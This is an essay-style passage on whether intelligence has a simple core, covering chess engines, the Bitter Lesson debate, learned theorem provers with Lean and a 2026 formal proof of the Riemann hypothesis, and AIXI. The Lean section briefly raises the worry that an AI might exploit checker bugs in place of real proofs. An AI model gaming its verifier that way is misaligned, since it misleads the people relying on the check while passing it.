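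AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on very different hardware, so the score isn't an exact measure of how much learning helped. But in a longer match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six.

Learning chess from experience was already an old idea when AlphaZero appeared. Silver and colleagues describe NeuroChess, a 1995 program that learned to evaluate positions from 175 hand-written features and won only 13% of its games against an ordinary chess program. Later learners reached master and even grandmaster strength, but still relied on traditional search. AlphaZero's procedure can be described in a page, but researchers took decades to find a version that worked, and it needed hardware that the earlier programs did not have.

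### Changing only the evaluation

In 2020 Stockfish's developers ran a cleaner experiment than the AlphaZero match by keeping their search and replacing the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can update most of the network's first layer instead of recalculating it, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. The new version searched only about half as many positions a second, but *Stockfish NNUE* reports that it gained at least 80 Elo points, enough to score about 61% against the old version.

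Human knowledge still played a part. The early networks learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching ahead with its hand-written evaluation function. They did better than that function partly because they learned from the results of that search. By 2024 the Stockfish team no longer needed the hand-written function, and they removed it in version 16.1.

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine in 2026, combines human design with learning. Version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to its release notes, and its developers gave its network extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat. For version 19, they added inputs describing pairs of pawns and trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open program that follows AlphaZero's method.

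Stockfish beats Leela, though not by much. It scored 57.5 out of 100 against Leela in the 2025 final of the main computer championship, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 out of 100 in its six most recent finals against Stockfish, by Uri Blass's count on the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). In 2026 Stockfish beat another engine, Reckless, for its twelfth title in a row, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports. In chess, then, learning has completely replaced the hand-written evaluation, but careful human engineering of the search and of the network's inputs still gives an advantage.

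### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) used chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision to argue that methods able to use far more computation eventually overtake those built on human knowledge. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan their projects as if the amount available were fixed, so they improve their programs by adding human knowledge. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but progress eventually levels off. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

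He also argues that the contents of minds, including our ideas of space, objects and other people, are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that designers should therefore build in only the methods for discovering them. In this version of the simple-core hypothesis, only the learner is simple, and everything it learns may be as complicated as the world.

Deep Blue contained thousands of features from human chess knowledge, so it fits Sutton's lesson less neatly than he suggests. He attributes its victory to massive search and reports that researchers who had tried to use the special structure of chess were dismayed. The later history of Stockfish supports him better, because its developers replaced the expert features and kept the search.

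Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, takes Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton's bitter lesson because it beat Leela with a network hundreds of times smaller and can run on a phone. This refutes the idea that the biggest network always wins, but it is weaker evidence against Sutton, whose lesson covers search as well as learning. Stockfish searches an enormous number of positions, and its small network learned from the evaluations of a large one that took a lot of computation to train.

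### What people still built in

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the following week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning moves the human work elsewhere. Even the image-recognition networks that Sutton praised had a structure designed by people. One such network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. Developers could correct it by collecting and labeling more pictures, but the labels would then contain the knowledge they had declined to program. Brooks wanted to count everything a system requires, including its designers' ingenuity, its data and its electricity. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain used 20.

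One of these objections doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because nobody labelled its 44 million games. The others do. Its chips used a lot of power, and people designed its network and its training. But they did that design work once for three games, whereas the makers of Stockfish and Elmo had spent years on one game each. Human effort that carries over to new problems is much better evidence for a simple core than effort that must be repeated for each one.

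Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, examines what DeepMind built in. He writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate, which would mean that k and r were zero and a was close to it. But programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, and a network structure that detects the same pattern anywhere on it. AlphaGo Zero also made use of the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board. Marcus points out that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had much less built in, with no rules and no tree search. He suspects that it would have failed at Go, though he had no test to cite.

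Silver and colleagues list the knowledge built into AlphaZero, and their list agrees with much of his. AlphaZero used perfect knowledge of the rules to simulate moves. Its inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board and the ways the pieces move. It adjusted the randomness of its exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and it stopped very long games, counting them as draws in chess and shogi.

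Later systems did without some of these things. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the Go board and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero still had a built-in tree search, but it learned to predict the consequences of moves, so the search no longer needed programmed rules. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned Atari games, although Marcus had expected that a system would need a broader set of innate machinery to play both kinds of game.

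Marcus is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but the built-in structure he lists is only weak evidence against the claim that its design was simple. A learner can have a lot of important structure built in and still have a short description. Programmers have written small working versions of AlphaZero in a few hundred lines of Python, well under Nielsen's thousand lines, though that count excludes the libraries the code calls.

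The case for simplicity would be weaker if every kind of problem needed different structure, as Marcus expected. He thought language would need innate operations on grammatical trees, vision would need geometry, and social life would need a built-in understanding of other minds. The evidence from language is against him so far, since the networks behind language models learned grammar without built-in trees. His argument does apply to poker, where players hide their cards, because DeepStack, the poker program he cites, needed related but different machinery.

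### A few deep ideas or a great mass of content

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing about a similar question since 2008. They mainly debated whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it would outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Their disagreement depended largely on where ability comes from. Yudkowsky emphasized architecture, a few deep ideas about how to build a mind, while Hanson emphasized content, a great mass of accumulated knowledge and specialized parts. Hanson titled one of his posts "I Heart Cyc".

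One of Hanson's examples is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood the main ideas long before others did, and his team used its own tools to build better ones. Even so, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. But the comparison with AI is loose, because Engelbart's tools could not discover the small insights themselves.

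AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had collected Go tactics for centuries, and the program started with none of them and played better. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, with one network instead of two. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's view implied that DeepMind would need to buy specialized parts from a large market of suppliers, but it didn't. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have bet against such speed. He also granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general intelligence.

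Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool with superhuman performance on a particular task, like those computer science already had for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he expected broad intelligence to need the same. He thought the complexity of a narrow program was weak evidence about this, and preferred to look at systems with broad abilities, of which the human brain was the best example available.

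Hanson was right that the result could not settle the dispute, since both men expected some simple tools to do very well on some narrow tasks. But it was some evidence against his view. Go had the kind of content he considered important, built up by many people over a long time, and that content turned out to be unnecessary. A few years later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple design and beat many specialized programs. Those models are a better reply to Hanson because they handle many kinds of task, though they also learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

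The dispute depends largely on what kind of knowledge a mind needs. The rules of Go determine which moves are good, so a program with enough computing power can work out Go tactics by itself. Self-play can't reveal which day the local bakery is closed or which drug damages the liver, because somebody has to observe such facts. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and doubted that it would slow an AI down much, since people learn such facts from one another. That may be true of facts that somebody has already written down. Even a well-designed learner has to wait for experiments or events to reveal the rest.

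### From closed games to the open world

Games suit a self-taught program because a computer can simulate them exactly with little computation, every game ends in a clear result, mistakes do no harm, and a copy of the program is always available as an opponent of the right strength. Marcus concludes that AlphaZero's methods may be enough for two-player games with no chance or hidden information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but he warns against assuming they are enough for other problems.

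Most problems outside games lack these advantages. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a startup founder who may wait ten years to find out whether the company succeeded. Sutton answers that a learner can keep predicting the final outcome and treat any rise in the prediction as a reward, much as a chess player is pleased to capture a piece long before the game ends. This helps with the delay, but the learner also needs experience to make those predictions, and it can't practice on millions of companies as it can on millions of games.

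AlphaZero was also limited in another way: its training procedure was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess could not play Go. When Patel raises this point about MuZero, Sutton replies that DeepMind wasn't trying to make one agent for all the games and that the idea has no such limit. Yet he also says that researchers have very few automatic methods for making a system apply what it learned in one situation to another. He thinks that when a network does this well, it is because people kept adjusting the design until it did. If he is right, the combination of search and learning still lacks a part that general intelligence needs, and nobody knows how simple that part is.

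Language models get around the lack of a simulator by learning from what people have written. Sutton calls it an "interesting question" whether they are an example of his lesson, since they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He objects that predicting text gives a system no goal in the world and so no way to tell whether it acted well. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that began with human games. He grants that the lesson describes seventy years of research and need not hold for the next seventy.

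That replacement has not happened. In late 2026, developers still train the strongest general systems on human text first, and then by trial and error. Trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, which provides something like the score of a game.

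## Mathematical proof: learned provers and formal checkers

Logicians have defined exactly what counts as a correct proof, which nobody could do for a good Go position. They did it with formal systems, which fix the symbols, the axioms (the statements to start from) and the rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Anyone can then check a step without understanding what the symbols mean. In *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from one such system. A programmer who wanted a computer to prove theorems could copy the rules from their book.

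### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw did this in 1956. Their program, the Logic Theorist, worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, using three main methods:

- **Substitution.** Look for an axiom or an earlier theorem that turns into the goal when other expressions replace its letters.
- **Detachment.** To prove B, look for a known statement of the form "A implies B", then try to prove A.
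- **Chaining.** To prove "A implies C", look for a known "A implies B", then try to prove "B implies C".

Theorem 2.01 of *Principia* follows from one axiom using only substitution and a definition. The theorem is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, where ¬ means "not". In words, a statement that implies its own negation is false. The axiom is (p ∨ p) → p, or "if p or p, then p". Substituting ¬p for p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "a implies b" as "not a, or b", so ¬p ∨ ¬p can be rewritten as p → ¬p, which gives the theorem.

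A much simpler program could also work in principle by listing every possible proof, shortest first, and stopping at one that ends in the theorem. It would eventually prove everything that has a proof. Newell, Simon and Shaw called it the British Museum algorithm, after the joke about monkeys typing out all the museum's books. If ten steps are possible at each point, there are 10^10 sequences of ten steps and 10^20 sequences of twenty. At a million sequences a second, a computer would take under three hours to try all the ten-step sequences and about three million years to try all the twenty-step ones.

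The Logic Theorist therefore relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that save work but can miss a proof. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) compared them to the methods people use. For example, the program counted the different letters in a statement and ignored statements that looked too different from the goal. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it tried and found a better proof of one than its makers expected.

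These theorems can be proved without heuristics. They concern only "and", "or", "not" and "implies", so a program can test one by trying every combination of true and false for its variables. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had written a program that systematically proved more than 200 of *Principia*'s theorems in a few minutes. But most mathematics involves claims about infinitely many objects, and Turing and Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every such claim, whether it has a proof.

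The number of possible steps also becomes infinite, because a proof can introduce any object its author likes. For example, the usual proof that for every number n there is a prime larger than n starts with n!, the product of all the numbers from 1 to n, and takes the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. If that prime were n or less, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so it would divide their difference, 1, which is impossible. This argument is easy to check but hard to find, because multiplication doesn't appear in the theorem's statement and a program has to pick n! + 1 out of infinitely many expressions. People never managed to write rules of thumb that made such choices well across mathematics.

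### Proof assistants

Checking a proof needs no such choices. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most popular one is Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, puts Mathlib, Lean's library of checked mathematics, at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines, from more than 700 contributors. A new proof can use anything in the library.

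The rule behind the Logic Theorist's detachment method has a three-line proof in Lean, adapted here from *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*:

```
theorem detachment (A B : Prop) : (A → B) → A → B := by
  intro f x
  exact f x
```

The first line states the theorem that if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true. The second line names the two assumptions, f for "A implies B" and x for "A". Lean treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The third line applies f to x, which gives a proof of B. If the last line were `exact x`, Lean would reject it, because x proves A and the goal is B.

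Commands such as `intro` and `exact`, called tactics, are small programs that build the full proof. Lean then passes the result to its kernel, a small program that checks whether it proves the theorem. Naskręcki (2026), in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 4*, explains that the tens of thousands of lines outside the kernel can have bugs without letting a false theorem through.

The kernel can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner wrote one with a proof of correctness. Some people worried that an AI would exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner had not seen any AI try this unless asked.

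Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who knows Lean can spot this error at once, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions that nobody has checked carefully.

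For decades people had to write formal proofs by hand. After Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack equal balls, the formal version took about 20 work-years.

### Training a prover on the checker

A formal checker can also grade a learner's proofs. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, uses Lean much as AlphaZero used the rules of chess. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its neural network, which has 3 billion parameters. Given what remains to be proved, the network generates tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. It first learned from large amounts of code and mathematical writing, then from 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib.

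After that it learned mainly from its own proofs. Chess has one starting position, but a prover needs a supply of problems. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions each, which produced 80 million formal statements. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The system picks a statement and decides at random whether to try to prove it or to disprove it.
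2. The network suggests tactics. Lean runs them, discards the invalid ones, and returns whatever is left to prove.
3. A tree search follows the most promising lines until Lean accepts a complete proof or the time runs out.
4. The system adds successful proofs to the training data and throws failed attempts away. The network learns to predict the tactics that worked.

Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so the network learns to prefer short proofs. If a step splits the goal into two parts that need three and seven more tactics, the position is worth −7 rather than −10, because only the longer branch counts. This encourages the program to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. Every part must be proved, so the search works first on the one that looks hardest.

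Many of the 80 million statements were bad translations. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right. The errors did little harm, because a mistranslated statement is still precise enough to prove or disprove. A prover that received Buzzard's false version of Fermat's theorem could disprove it by substituting zeros and learn from the disproof. AlphaProof had no opponent to keep the problems at the right level of difficulty, so it favoured statements that its network solved only some of the time.

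The main training took as much computation as one of Google's chips does in 80,000 days, and translating the problems took even more. The trained system solved 33% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, with two minutes of one chip's time per problem, and 44% with twelve hours. For the hardest problems, it also generated hundreds of thousands of variations on each one and trained on those. This raised the figure to 58% but took 500 days of one chip's time per problem.

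At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It took two to three days on each. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean beforehand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

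Hubert and colleagues warned that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts and that research would also require new ones. A year later, learned systems were proving some of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

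and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s, where the sum itself no longer works. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. If so, the prime numbers follow a smooth estimate of their frequency about as closely as they possibly could.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions. It is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks that is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports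 that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists what they checked. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, so a mistake like the one with Fermat's theorem was unlikely. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a similar one, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

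Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked both versions and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short one proves exactly the same theorems and that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The length of the first version therefore greatly overstated how much information the proof contains.

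A formal proof contains even less information by Kolmogorov's measure. Now that we know the statement has a proof, we also know that the British Museum algorithm would find one given enough time. That program would need little more than Lean's kernel and the definitions in the statement, but it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. Claude is a far larger program, and it took part in a search that lasted only weeks.

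People do not yet understand the proof well. With the help of several AI models, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to it, which still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. A formal check is very strong evidence that a theorem is true, but it doesn't explain why.

### Who found the proofs?

Explicit rules succeeded in mathematics as a standard of correctness. People wrote Lean's kernel by hand and understand its rules, and it can check a proof that no person has read. Common sense has no such standard, which is one reason Cyc's rules could not check everyday reasoning in the same way. But a kernel only accepts or rejects proofs, and in those by AlphaProof and Claude, learned networks chose most of what to try.

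Hand-written programs can still find proofs, and in some areas they do it extremely well. The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in 2024, examined which laws about a single operation that combines two things imply which others. For example, the law that every product is the same, x∗y = u∗w, implies that order doesn't matter, x∗y = y∗x. The law that brackets don't matter, (x∗y)∗z = x∗(y∗z), does not imply this. Joining pieces of text obeys the bracket law, but "ab" followed by "c" is not "c" followed by "ab". *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that people and programs together settled all 22,028,942 such questions for the 4,694 simplest laws.

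In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025), Janota then gave the same questions to Vampire, a prover that searches by rules people wrote. Vampire proved every implication that holds and refuted the vast majority of those that don't. Equations suit this kind of search because the proofs use few kinds of step, mostly replacing one expression with an equal one. Vampire's proofs can be hard to read, but software can help by shortening them. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a tool that cut one of them from 151 steps to 10.

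Learned provers also use hand-written solvers. AlphaProof, for example, can use the tactic `linarith`, which handles simple inequalities. Given that x and y are both at least 2 and that 2x + y is at most 5, `linarith` combines the first two facts to show that 2x + y is at least 6, which contradicts the third. The network only has to recognize that `linarith` will work and write its name. So hand-written methods are still useful for finding proofs, though learning has taken over the choices that nobody could write rules for.

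How much people contributed to the Riemann proof is harder to judge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. By his account, he had the idea of combining two methods that had worked together in a much simpler problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. But "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote, and its suggestion of how many times to repeat one construction astonished him. His guidance evidently mattered, but one case can't show whether Claude would have failed without it. Expert guidance isn't always necessary. Most of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarizes.

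The larger human contribution came earlier, in the large body of existing mathematics that AlphaProof and Claude both learned from. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with the rules of chess and no human games. AlphaProof's learning procedure is close to AlphaZero's, which is good evidence that one short procedure can work in very different subjects, but not evidence that it could have produced the same results from the axioms alone.

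## AIXI: a one-line definition of general intelligence

The British Museum algorithm is a complete theorem prover that takes very few lines to write, if running time doesn't matter. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published something similar for intelligence in general. AIXI is a one-line equation for an agent that learns about any world a computer could simulate and acts to collect as much reward there as possible. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. If he is right, intelligence has a very simple principle.

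### Predicting with every program

AIXI makes its predictions by a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects this kind of reasoning with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations and with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

In Solomonoff's method, an explanation is a program that prints the observations so far and then continues. A program p of |p| bits gets the weight 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves it. This is also the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a coin for every bit. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the rule in two formulas:

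P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p whose output begins with x,

P(a | x) = P(xa) / P(x).

*P*(*x*) is the total weight of the programs that fit the data *x*. The probability that the symbol *a* comes next is the share of this weight that belongs to programs that print *a* next.

Suppose the data are 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10, because the k-th number is 2k. But Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Another program could simply repeat the four numbers for ever. If these were the only candidates, with lengths made up for the example, the calculation would be:

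| Program | Length | Weight | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 2k | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 10 | 88.8% |
| Repeat 2, 4, 6, 8 | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 2 | 11.1% |
| Print the long formula | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 58 | 0.1% |

If the next number is 2, only the repeating program still fits, and its probability rises to 100%. The full method does the same with infinitely many programs.

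It learns quickly whenever a short program generates the data. We can measure this by giving a forecaster a loss of −log₂ q bits each time something happens to which it gave probability q. The loss is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and one bit if it gave 50%. The total loss on the data x is then −log₂ P(x). If a program of 1,000 bits generates the data, its weight is always part of the sum, so P(x) never falls below 2^(−1,000) and the total loss never exceeds 1,000 bits, even over a million symbols. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves a more general version that also covers data with an element of chance.

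### Choosing actions

An agent must also act. At each step t it performs an action a_t, and its environment returns an observation o_t and a reward r_t. AIXI treats the environment as an unknown program q. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the equation as follows:

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} (r_t + … + r_{t+m}) Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_{t+m}) = o_1 r_1…o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^(−ℓ(q))

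It is easiest to read from right to left:

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight for an environment program of ℓ(q) bits.
- The sum over q includes every program that would return exactly these observations and rewards, o_1 r_1 to o_{t+m} r_{t+m}, if a universal computer U ran it on the actions a_1 to a_{t+m}. The part before step t is the agent's real history, and the rest is one possible future.
- r_t + … + r_{t+m} is the total reward in that future, which extends m steps ahead.
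- Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. The arg max at the front is the action to perform now.

This is much like the search in a chess program, except that it averages over the environment's possible replies instead of assuming the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

The equation makes the agent gather information when doing so raises its expected reward, without a separate term for curiosity. In Tiger, a game Veness and colleagues used as a test, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening loses one point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at once is worth −45 points on average. After one listen, opening the door that seems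 safe is worth −6.5. After two listens that agree, the chance of being right is 97%, and opening the door is worth about +6.7. An agent that compares whole futures will therefore give up points to listen before it opens a door.

There are other short formulas besides Hutter's. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents a universal agent that predicts its own future reward directly instead of predicting the whole environment. AIXI is separate from the world it models, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their world.

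### A score for every agent

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the same idea into a measure of intelligence. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no single environment can dominate the score. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and environments with lower complexity count for more.

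Deep Blue scores very low by this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

The measure can also rank an agent that fails above one that succeeds. In one of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note, so a sensible player soon says "Yes" every time, but the stranger shoots anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. A player too dull to notice the pattern might survive by luck. This adds little to its score, because a game with a special rule for round thirteen takes more bits to describe than the same game without it.

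AIXI has the highest possible score, but this result is weaker than it sounds because Legg and Hutter built the measure from AIXI's own equation. The measure gives simpler environments more weight, and anyone who rejects that weighting can reject the ranking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for this weighting.

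### Why the equation is not a recipe

No computer can calculate AIXI's actions, however fast it is. Finding P(x) requires knowing which programs will ever print x. A program that has run for a year and printed nothing may print x tomorrow or never, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which. A computer can keep adding the weights of programs as they print x, so its total only rises towards the true value. But a prediction divides one such total by another, and the ratio can rise or fall, so more computing does not guarantee a better estimate, as Sterkenburg explains. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats this as the main obstacle. The score has the same problem, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that it does not lead directly to a practical test.

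Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each at most t steps per action. It then follows the program with the best provable guarantee of future reward. Hutter showed that this agent is at least as intelligent, by his ordering, as any other agent within the same limits. Each action takes about t × 2^l steps. If l is 224 bits, the length of the one-line program that prints ten thousand ones, 2^l is already about 3 × 10^67.

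The mathematician Warren Smith independently reached a similar result. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) reports a mathematical definition of intelligence and a "remarkably short program" that meets it, which he calls a universally asymptotically competitive intelligence. He credits Hutter with similar ideas a few years earlier. Smith considers his program a success in mathematics but not in engineering, because it would run for a very long time before doing anything interesting.

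These constructions prove that a very short program can meet a demanding definition of intelligence. But someone who doubts that intelligence has a simple core can accept this and still expect that an intelligent program would have to be long to finish within a human lifetime.

### Nine small games

Veness and colleagues built an agent that approximates both halves of the equation. For planning, it replaces the exhaustive look-ahead with a tree search that samples possible futures. For prediction, instead of all programs, it uses only sets of rules that predict the next bit from the most recent ones, such as "after 01, the next bit is 1 nine times in ten". The agent averages over an enormous number of these sets and gives more weight to the smaller ones. A known algorithm computes this average exactly and quickly.

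They tested the agent on nine games without telling it the rules. In a small maze where a mouse looks for cheese, it needed 2,500 steps of experience to play almost perfectly. Tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random took 500,000 steps, and a form of poker with only three cards took five million. The agent also learned a game called Tiger and how to beat a rock-paper-scissors player who always repeated rock after winning with it. On an ordinary workstation of the time, choosing an action took between a tenth of a second and 13 seconds.

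The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and hints of food. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless.

The agent was less general than this list suggests, because its designers chose separately for each game how far back it looked, how far ahead it planned and how often it tried random actions. It needed the random actions because it couldn't plan far enough ahead to see the value of exploring. Its memory covered at most 96 bits in any of the games, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

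The experiment shows that AIXI can guide the design of a working learner. But the learner became practical only when its designers dropped almost all the programs in Solomonoff's sum and kept a family that suited small games. David Silver, one of the designers, later led the work on AlphaZero, which also combines learning with tree search.

### No free lunch

Every approximation has to favour some patterns over others, and the no-free-lunch theorem explains why. David Wolpert proved the best-known version in the 1990s. In the simplest case, a learner sees two bits and must predict the third. Whatever it predicts after 00, it is right about one of 000 and 001 and wrong about the other. The same goes for 01, 10 and 11, so it is right about exactly four of the eight possible strings. Averaged over all possible strings, no learner does better than random guessing.

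This rules out a learner that succeeds without any assumptions, as the example in which 0 probably goes to 0 also shows. It does not determine how much a learner must assume. The average counts every string equally, and nearly all long strings are patternless. But the data people care about, such as text, pictures and measurements, usually compress well. A learner can give up on the patternless strings, where no learner could succeed anyway, and do better on the rest.

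Solomonoff's method assumes only that some program generates the data. Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) prove that the method is, in one sense, the best a learner can do. They give the universal computer access to background knowledge and show that another predictor can beat the method only to the extent that someone has built information about the data into that predictor.

Sterkenburg doubts that such results help anyone design a real learner. Solomonoff's method succeeds on every computable sequence only because it is uncomputable, and any runnable program loses this advantage. He adds that every learning program counts as an approximation of the method for some choice of universal computer, so the advice to approximate it rules out no program. He applies this argument to a 2025 finding by Mingard and colleagues that certain neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute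 simple functions. Some researchers liken this tendency to Solomonoff's weights. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be important, but as a fact about one particular bias, and researchers still have to work out which kinds of data that bias suits.

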